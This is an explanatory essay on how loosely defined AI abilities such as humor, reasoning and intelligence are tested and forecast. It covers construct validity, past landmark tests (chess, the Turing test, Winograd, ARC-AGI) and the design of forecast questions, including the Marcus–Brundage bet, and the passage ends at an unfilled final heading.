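# How to tell whether a test shows a loosely defined AI ability, and what that means for forecasts

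## What is being forecast when an ability has no agreed definition

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often concern abilities that have no agreed definition, such as humor, persuasion, planning or reasoning. One such forecast is "AI will be as funny as a professional comedy writer by the end of 2028." To check it, someone has to choose a test, but a system may pass the test without having the ability, or fail it despite having the ability. Psychologists met the same problem when they set out to measure intelligence and personality, which cannot be measured directly. Since the 1950s they have developed a body of ideas for dealing with it, called construct validity, which AI researchers have recently begun to use.

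The comedy forecast has a date and a standard of comparison, but people could still disagree about whether it came true. Suppose that in a blind comparison before January 2029, 400 people rate fifty one-liners by an AI system slightly higher than fifty by the staff writers of a late-night television show. A producer then asks the same system for a half-hour comedy script, and nobody wants to film the result. Ana thinks the forecast came true, because strangers found the system's jokes at least as funny as the professionals'. Ben thinks it did not, because comedy writers earn their living by writing shows, and the system cannot write one.

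Ana and Ben accept all the same facts. A second audience of 4,000 would not change Ben's mind, because he never doubted that the one-liners were funny. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the same pattern in arguments over fair algorithms. People seem to be disputing which formula measures fairness, but they actually disagree about what fairness is, and more measurement does not settle that kind of dispute.

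The lack of an agreed definition also undermines the probabilities in people's forecasts. Say that in 2026 Ana gave the comedy forecast an 80% chance and Ben gave it 20%. The average, 50%, is not the probability of any particular outcome. If someone had asked them about the one-liners and the scripts separately, they might have agreed on both.

### From the word to the rules

Ana and Ben would have done better to keep four things apart.

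| Link in the chain | What it is | In the comedy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Loose word | An everyday term with all its meanings | "Funny" |
| Construct | The attribute that someone means by the word | The ability to write new material that makes an adult audience laugh |
| Indicator | An observable result that stands for the construct | The average rating of the system's one-liners in a blind comparison |
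| Resolution criteria | The written rules that decide whether the forecast came true | "True if, by December 31, 2028, at least 400 adults rate fifty of the system's lines no lower on average than fifty by staff writers" |

A construct is an attribute that people can't observe directly and must infer from behavior. Jacobs and Wallach contrast height with socioeconomic status. People can measure height with a ruler and reduce the small errors by averaging many readings. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, wealth, education and occupation, and decide which of these to use and how to combine them. Being funny is more like socioeconomic status than height, because people have to infer it from evidence such as laughter, and people also laugh out of politeness or because others are laughing.

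A forecaster can avoid an undefined construct by predicting something observable. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, from a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra. A forecast about a criterion might be that the system's one-liners will outscore the staff writers' on a named website by a named date. Ana and Ben could not argue about that for long. But hardly anyone wants to know about the website, and forecasters keep using loose words because those words name what people are curious about. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) makes the point for mathematics, arguing that users and policymakers care less about how a system does on a particular set of problems than about whether it can do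 mathematics, because they may want it to file taxes or teach children.

Operationalization turns a loose word into a specified task, scoring rule and threshold. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide this process into more stages, using a scheme from political science. They start with everything people associate with a word, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments such as scoring rules and guidelines for raters, and apply the instruments to get measurements. (They use "operationalization" only for building the instruments.) They want defining the word to be a separate stage so that people with no technical training can take part in it. A comedy writer, for example, probably knows more than a machine-learning engineer about what comedy writing involves. A forecast goes through much the same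 stages, but it has to end with rules because the measurements don't exist yet.

### Where the errors enter

The word can cause confusion before anyone has chosen a test, as it did with Ana's 80% and Ben's 20%. Words that people ordinarily use to describe one another cause a subtler problem. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that people who hear "reasoning" applied to a machine understand it as they would for a person, and assume the machine has related abilities too. Similarly, someone who hears that a colleague has written fifty good one-liners will expect that colleague to know which of them are wrong for a wedding speech. That is often a safe guess about a person, but nobody has the same grounds for making it about an AI system.

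Choosing a construct removes some of this vagueness but can introduce an error. The word "new" in the table's version matters a good deal, because a system that retells forgotten jokes from the 1970s may delight its audience without having written anything new. If Ana and Ben leave that word out of their definition, they count memory as wit. Leaving out scripts would decide the matter in Ana's favor, perhaps without their noticing.

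For AI systems, the indicator usually comes from a benchmark or a demonstration. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, observe that people often make claims about the reasoning when they have measured only the accuracy.

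A demonstration shows what a system can do on one occasion or a few, usually under favorable conditions. For example, an actor might perform a comedy set that a system wrote. Benchmark scores generally describe average performance, whereas a demonstration gives evidence about the best a system can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for more trials on long, messy, real-world tasks, but concede that a single success under good conditions reveals little about a typical attempt. A person could have chosen a hilarious ten-minute set from 300 drafts. Whether that set shows that the system is funny depends, again, on how the construct is defined.

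Either sort of indicator can mismeasure the ability. Ratings of one-liners don't show whether a system can write scripts, and raters cannot tell a new joke from an old one they don't know. An indicator can also understate a system's ability. If the developer has trained the system to avoid anything offensive, it may refuse half the prompts in a comedy test, and its low score will then reflect company policy more than a lack of humor. People also tend to pick indicators for convenience. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, warns that the decision to automate grading creates pressure toward constructs that a machine can score easily. One-liners are short, cheap to rate and easy to compare, unlike a season of television, so the comedy test is likely to be about one-liners even if its designers agree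 with Ben.

A forecast can use good indicators and still have poor rules for resolving it. The criteria in the table require a comparison with 400 raters by the end of 2028. If nobody runs one, the forecast resolves as false, no matter how funny AI systems are by then.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability, the consistency of a measurement across items, raters or repetitions, is easy to confuse with construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. People often shorten the definition of construct validity to "the test measures what it is supposed to measure". One reason this shorter version proved inadequate, according to the textbook treatment *Reliability and Validity* (2018), is that social science constructs are often too hard to define for anyone to check a test against them. The longer definition therefore refers to evidence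 for a particular reading of the score. Theorists still disagree about what sort of evidence should count, but a test can clearly support one reading and fail to support another. For example, ratings of fifty one-liners may be good evidence about how well a model writes one-liners but poor evidence about how well it writes comedy.

A test can be very reliable and have no validity at all. In a hypothetical example, an automated judge scores five joke writers from 0 to 100. Each writer submits twenty jokes, and the judge scores every set twice. A live audience hears the same jokes, and someone counts how many get a laugh.

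| Writer | Average words per joke | Judge's score, first run | Judge's score, second run | Jokes that got a laugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 82 | 81 | 11 |
| B | 48 | 75 | 76 | 4 |
| C | 35 | 66 | 65 | 8 |
| D | 22 | 58 | 59 | 13 |
| E | 12 | 49 | 50 | 6 |

No score changes by more than a point between runs, and the writers' ranking stays the same, so this judge would pass a check for consistency alone.

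A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when neither helps predict the other. For n writers it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each writer's two ranks. Between the judge's two runs every difference is zero, so the correlation is 1. Between the judge and the audience, the differences for writers A to E are 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1 places. Their squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120, which is 0. The column of word counts explains these results, because the judge's ranking is the same as the ranking by length.

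Running the judge another hundred times would not expose the fault. We can write each score as x = t + b + e, where t is the part that comes from the writer's humor, b is whatever else pushes the score the same way every time, and e is chance. Averaging over many runs brings e close to zero but does not change b. Jacobs and Wallach likewise note that the average of many ruler readings approaches the true height only if the ruler is unbiased. For this judge, b is almost the whole score, and detecting it takes a fact from outside the test, such as the word counts or the laughs. The laughs are also just an indicator of humor, taken from one audience on one night.

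Length is a realistic cause, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of AI models that serve as judges.

### Fixing the test years ahead

A psychologist who finds a fault like this can repair the test and give it again. Someone who writes a forecast question has much less freedom to do so, because changing the rules after forecasting starts would change what people had already forecast. Anthony (2019) posted a question about AI humor, *When will an AI pass the laugh test?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus in August 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. It has drawn 97 forecasters and is due to stay open until January 2050, so rules written in 2019 may have to fit whatever systems exist in the 2040s.

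A psychologist can also try a test out on the kind of people who will eventually take it, but nobody in 2026 can try a comedy test on the systems of 2028. Wallach and colleagues argue that evidence of validity from one context may not hold in another, so testers have to re-examine a test whenever they use it in a new context. Forecasters can't do this until the forecast comes due, when it is too late to change the test. If the 2026 systems that write better one-liners also write better scripts, a question writer could reasonably use one-liners as a stand-in for comedy writing in general. A 2028 system might still excel at one and be hopeless at the other.

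That can happen if its developers trained it on the test. NAAIMES cautions that training on a benchmark's contents, or even just its format, may raise a system's score above what it would get on unfamiliar material, and notes that evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping questions or answers private. The organizer of a forecast question can also hide the individual items, but forecasters still need to know what kind of task will count and how well a system must do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that turning a task into a benchmark means spelling it out in detail, and that developers can then optimize their systems for exactly that task. So the precise rules that let Ana and Ben settle their forecast also tell developers what to optimize for, two years or more in advance. For example, if the rules name a website where the public votes on jokes, developers could train on its archive of past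 votes.

Practice on the test need not ruin it. Comedians improve by trying lines on audiences, and a system that learned from many different audiences' laughter might end up funny by Ben's standard as well as Ana's. The effect of practice depends on how much of the ability the test covers. If the test covers most of comedy writing, practicing on it would be hard to distinguish from learning to write comedy, but if the judge rewards length, practice would produce longer jokes.

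Humor, persuasion and planning are hard to test for different reasons. Humor can only be judged by the people who laugh, and they differ by age, country and mood. A researcher has to decide whose laughter counts and find a way to tell an invented joke from a remembered one. Persuasion has outcomes a researcher can record, such as whether people change their stated opinion or hand over money. But an opinion that shifts a minute after reading may shift back within a month, and the facts may have been good enough to persuade the reader whoever presented them. A computer can often check whether a sequence of steps reaches a goal, which makes planning seem the easiest of the three to test. But such checks work best on problems with fixed rules, and a correct plan may come from remembering a similar problem, with very little planning.

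## Tasks once treated as proof of intelligence

If a correct plan can come from memory and a good joke from an old joke book, one remedy is to choose a task so demanding that nobody could fake it. Researchers have proposed such tasks for machine intelligence since at least 1950. Their arguments usually take this form, where X is an ability and T is a task:

- Only a system with X could do T.
- This system does T.
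- So this system has X.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Checking whether a system does T is usually easy, since T is something like winning a chess match or answering a list of questions. The premise that only a system with X can do T is harder to establish, because it rules out every way of doing T without X. A single system that does T without X would refute it, but recognizing such a system requires evidence about X that does not come from T. Someone who says "it won, but it can't be intelligent, because it's a computer" has not given such evidence, and so has not found a counterexample.

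### Chess

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gave several reasons for starting with chess. One was that people generally believe skillful play requires thinking, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested in a 1958 paper that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

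In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and formal systems, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built purely for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to discuss poetry. In his view, real intelligence includes the ability to step outside whatever system one is working in, so a program with that ability would not be limited to chess.

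Yet 29 years earlier, Shannon had described a way to play chess without anything of the kind. The program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions it reaches with a formula that counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on, with small adjustments for factors such as mobility. Then it works backward, assuming the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. It cannot search to the end of the game because there are, by Shannon's estimate, about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations.

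Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM built for chess, did much the same thing at 200 million moves a second (Kasparov, 2010). It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls that AI researchers enjoyed the victory but were dismayed by the method, because their predecessors had dreamed of a machine that played with human creativity and intuition.

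*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which the computer scientist Davis wrote after the 1996 match, gives evidence that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. It lists questions about chess that the program could not answer, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. The list is a little unfair, since nobody had given Deep Blue a way to receive questions. But adding one would not have helped, because IBM had built the machine to choose moves. The claim that only a generally intelligent program could beat the champion was false by a wide margin, since the program that did it could not even discuss chess.

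### The Turing test

Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that settling whether machines can think by studying how people use the word "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. To avoid arguing over a definition, he proposed a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator will now be wrong as often as before.

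That comparison is the only pass mark in the game. Turing separately forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out that people later mistook this forecast for the pass mark.

The mistake made headlines in June 2014, when a program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats at a London event that it was human, as Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the threshold as 30% and reports the complaint that the boy's character hid the program's odd answers. The organizers' announcement, the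 University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called it the first time a program had passed the test. If T means fooling a third of the judges for five minutes, Goostman did T, but hardly anyone who read the transcripts would have credited it with X.

Large language models did much better, and under stricter conditions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then tried to pick the person. The participants were psychology undergraduates and paid online volunteers. Some models received background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based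 chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A later experiment ran for fifteen minutes instead of five.

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit in a study conducted in Finnish in May 2026. They asked the model to write its own role instructions and predicted in advance that Finnish judges would identify it as a machine.

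| Study | System | Time limit | Games | Judge picked the machine as the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 35% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 37 | 3% |
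| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |

Short time limits probably don't explain why other researchers reported passes, though Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may. Game length did not predict accuracy in their own data, GPT-5 passed at fifteen minutes, and the Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. It may matter more that Temtsin and colleagues tested an older model and told it to write in formal language. Their human comparison is still useful. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16 of 37 games, so a 50% pass mark is at least close to what Turing's own rule would give.

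The Finnish pass is weaker evidence than it looks. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is an easier standard to meet with fewer games. With 36 games, judges could be correct anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds of the time and the model would still pass. GPT-4.5's result does not have this problem, because interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

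Machines now pass the Turing test, but Jones and Bergen's data make it hard to believe that only an intelligent system could. Telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, with instructions about slang, doubled how often interrogators judged it human, presumably without doubling its intelligence. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona, which was judged human 21% of the time. Interrogators mostly made small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness human for not knowing something, so displaying an ability can make a machine fail.

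Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks cannot fully explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual human in the next chat window. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. Segersven and Henttonen similarly argue that it measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and add that doing so takes more competence than critics acknowledge. Both descriptions fit the results better than "intelligence" does, but most people who asked whether a machine would ever pass the Turing test had something else in mind.

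### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was meant to be as convincing a test as conversation but harder to game. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis, who had catalogued Deep Blue's limitations, wrote most of the test sentences, at a rate of three pairs an hour.

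The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." What is too large? The trophy, obviously. If the last word is "small" instead, the answer becomes the suitcase. Choosing correctly seems to require knowing how objects fit into containers, which is the kind of thing people call common sense. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this that meets six conditions:

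1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different thing in each sentence.
4. Simple restrictions on which words go together do not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills cannot be pregnant.
5. Word frequency does not give it away either. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can guess the answer from how often "racecar" and "fast" appear together.
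6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader never notices the ambiguity.

The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Any clue outside the switched words points to the same answer in both sentences, so a program that relies on it will be right only half the time, the same as guessing. People get around 95%.

The challenge looked hard for several years. Six systems entered its only contest, in 2016, and none did much better than chance. The best scored 58% on an opening set of 60 pronoun problems, before the contest had reached the true schemas. These problems came from existing texts and were easier to collect than schemas. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%. Both models had learned from huge quantities of text, and researchers had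 then trained them further on pronoun problems.

Kocijan and colleagues say there was little evidence that the models had common sense, though their support for this claim varies in strength. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences break the fifth condition. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program could answer this just from the fact that people repair roofs far more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right in this way and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these flaws cannot explain a score of 90%. A 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to close off shortcuts, and the models' performance dropped significantly. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

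The builders of the challenge wanted problems that people find easy, answers that are easy to mark, and an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge met the first two goals but not the third. The builders had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so as well. They had also rejected a suggestion that systems should explain their answers, because nobody knew how to grade the explanations.

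AI systems have improved greatly since 2022, and a current model may well have the common sense that the 2019 models lacked. But passing the test would not prove that it does, because a system has already passed without having common sense.

In an email to Davis on February 5, 2011, eight years before the successes, Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He wrote that the sentences were just one type of example among thousands, and that a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks that worked on that type. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, remarked that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

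### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests came from doubts that this kind of success shows intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at any one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The test relies on the claim that only a solver able to learn rules on the spot could solve puzzles with unfamiliar rules.

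In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, used grid puzzles that people could still solve but that required combining several rules or reading a symbol in context. On these, o3 scored 3% (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The drop does not show that o3 had lost an ability, because the second score came from a later release and the new puzzles were deliberately harder for machines. Still, people could infer very little from the 76% score about how o3 would handle closely related puzzles.

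In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and how the environment works by acting in it. People could solve every environment at launch, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

That gap lasted about eight months. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra got the perfect score with a harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored with the same harness, as Mowshowitz reported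 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The adapted harness may have done some of the learning for the model, or the standard one may have held the model back. The two scores are compatible with either explanation. Nobody has yet produced an equivalent of Davis's bishop question for ARC-AGI-3, a simple task that Astra can't do but that a system with the ability surely could. Until someone does, the "only" claim remains unrefuted for the third version, although the first two versions are a reason to be careful with it.

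### Bad tests or moving goalposts?

Some people accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts. On this account, skeptics claim that a machine could never do a certain task without real intelligence. When a machine does it, they decide that the task never required intelligence and name a new one. If the charge is right, no result will ever satisfy them.

Another reading is that the tests were invalid and people discovered this by watching machines pass them. The best evidence for deciding between the two readings is an objection that someone recorded before a machine passed the test, since nobody can have invented it to explain away the success.

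By this standard the Winograd challenge was a bad test. Kocijan and colleagues name three researchers besides Hofstadter and Hovy who raised doubts between 2012 and 2015, when machines were still close to guessing. Objections to the Turing test go back further. Segersven and Henttonen trace the complaint that a pass shows only surface mimicry to the philosophers John Searle, in 1980, and Ned Block, in 1981. The demand for a stricter version also predates the recent passes, since three of Temtsin's team complained in 2022 that nobody was following Turing's instructions. Bergen did reinterpret the test after the passes, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they force "us to rethink what it measures". But he was drawing on the questions interrogators had asked, which nobody could have known in advance. Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, wrote in his 2019 paper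 that one of the test's weaknesses was that nobody had yet established its validity.

The charge of moving goalposts is strongest for chess. Davis recalls, "if memory serves", that Hofstadter's prediction seemed far-fetched in 1979, but this is weaker evidence than a record from the time. Davis's list of things that Deep Blue could not do predates Kasparov's defeat, though by then the machine could already beat almost everyone else. Kasparov called it a mistake to treat chess as a symbol of general intelligence, but only in 2010, thirteen years after losing. Hofstadter clearly changed position. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he said he used to think that chess required thought and now realized that it didn't.

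Hofstadter's change of mind was a reasonable response to a counterexample, because he gave up a claim about chess, kept the same idea of thinking, and admitted that he had been wrong. It would have been worse to keep the claim about chess and add a new requirement to "thinking" so that Deep Blue no longer qualified. Shannon had predicted that people would have to either admit that machines think or narrow the concept of thinking, but Hofstadter took a third option and decided that chess had never needed as much thinking as people had supposed.

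The dates are limited evidence. Kocijan and colleagues name five people who warned them and turned out to be right, but they had no reason to count people who warned about other tests and turned out to be wrong. If critics object to nearly every proposed test, we should expect to find an early objection to each failed test, and finding one shows little about the critics' judgment. Tests that held up also attract less notice, so the history of famous tests probably makes tests in general look worse than they are.

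It also leaves out the tasks that no machine has done, because a counterexample needs a system that succeeds. The Loebner Prize, a Turing-style contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, reserved its gold medal for a machine with a robot body, and nobody won it. Perhaps only an intelligent machine could have, though the same claim about chess looked just as safe in 1979.

Anyone who proposes a test can ask beforehand whether a pass would be convincing. At a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the designers of the Winograd challenge to imagine that a system had succeeded, and whether that alone would convince them of its intelligence. Ana could ask Ben the same question about her test of fifty one-liners. If Ben says no today, Ana knows that her test will not settle their argument, and nobody can accuse him of moving the goalposts in 2029. If he says yes but changes his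 mind when the system succeeds, he should give her a reason as specific as the one in the bishop example.

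## How a loose ability becomes a forecast question

Suppose Ben agrees that a system with well-rated one-liners will count as funny. He and Ana still have to write this down as a question that a stranger could resolve in 2029. *Best practices for question writing*, from the AI Forecasting Dictionary project, lists six ways technical questions fail to capture what their writers wanted to know.

### Six faults

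Ana and Ben began with the fault of ambiguity, using a term with several meanings. The usual example in AI is "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). The same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic, wrote that the model's success on the ARC-AGI tests was impressive but no proof of AGI (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). Bauschard settled on "proto-AGI". A forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 could therefore be called right, wrong or nearly right.

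A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover something that might happen. Suppose a question resolves as true when a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article found that the software was better in a few settings and worse in most others, nobody would know how to resolve the question. Including a number does not prevent this. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that within three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code, without specifying whose code or how to count it. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone who thinks the number of lines is relevant would have to score the forecast again.

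An event can also fit a question's wording but not its intent, which the dictionary calls a spurious resolution. For example, a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab might resolve as true if the United States took over Ford to rescue its car business, because Ford had a division researching self-driving cars. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting sites are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". He also reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. Better forecasters don't fix this problem, because even a perfect forecaster who foresaw the Ford takeover would answer 100%, and readers would learn nothing about AI labs.

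A forecast question has what the dictionary calls a trivial pathway when its outcome depends mainly on something other than the ability. One of the dictionary's examples is the question of when an AI that uses no hardcoded knowledge will first play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. The game is of interest because players have to predict how structures will collapse. But few people were entering the yearly competition, so a forecaster would do better to consider whether anyone with money and skill would try.

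The last two faults are badly chosen thresholds and scoring systems that reward forecasters for giving probabilities they don't believe. AI may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, so the answer to a question about 100% could depend on a few odd jobs like underwater basket weaving. And someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035 will score best by entering the lowest probability the site allows, because no one would be alive to receive points if it happened.

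Fixing one of these faults often causes another. If Ana replaces "funny" with a rating on a named website, the question is no longer ambiguous, but the answer may depend on whether the website still exists in 2028. If she adds that a judge may accept any similar rating, she and Ben can argue about which ratings are similar.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

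The tasks come in three groups, which appear to follow the order of the list:

- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require the skill of an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
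- Four are at the limit of what the best people can do: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A system that does everything in the first two groups has completed six tasks and needs two more. One could be converting proofs, but the other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery worthy of a famous prize. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but a close contest will probably depend on what the judges think of a novel or a film script.

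Marcus and Brundage will choose the judges by mutual agreement and give them broad discretion, including months to decide if they need it. The judges will assess whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A task can therefore count even if no company has attempted it, which avoids the Angry Birds problem. But the judges may have to estimate how well a system that nobody built would have done.

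The film task requires the system to "know when to laugh", which is close to what people mean by understanding a comedy, but Marcus and Brundage don't say how to check it. A tester could record a cinema audience, note every moment when at least half of it laughs, and require the system to identify 80% of those moments with few false alarms. Any two testers would then reach the same verdict. But a system might find the moments from the pauses actors leave after jokes, and a viewer with a better sense of humor than the crowd would fail the test. A judge will learn more by asking the system why a line is funny, though another judge may disagree about the answer. The task is stricter about contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. The film must be new to the system, and the system may not read reviews.

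"Oscar-caliber" is even less precise. Anyone can check whether a screenplay has won an Oscar, but the writing awards go to produced films, so a win would also depend on producers, actors and a director. The bet is about the quality of the writing, and adding "caliber" removes the need for an actual win. But the judges then have to decide whether the standard is a typical winner, a typical nominee or the weakest script that ever won, and any of these would be a reasonable choice.

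The proof task looks like the most objective of the ten, because a computer can check the result. The original version required the system to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the structure of the challenge and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. Marcus and Brundage then softened it. The system now has to convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that someone could trace back to those libraries by reading at most N further pages, where N is "TBA".

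The new version is easier to score but no longer covers arbitrary proofs. It is also stricter than the original wording, because a system that converts any given paper with 95% probability would convert all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Besides choosing N, the judges still have to confirm that each formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, since a proof checker can only confirm that the formal proof is valid.

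The bet has no official score yet, nearly thirteen months before its deadline. Taylor thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps do the reading-comprehension task. On September 3, 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges will decide what is feasible for AI, which may be more than anyone has demonstrated. Later that month, AI apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a proof can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an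 83% chance of winning, but there were only 54 of them and the forecast is almost two years old.

### Ten forecasts, scored early

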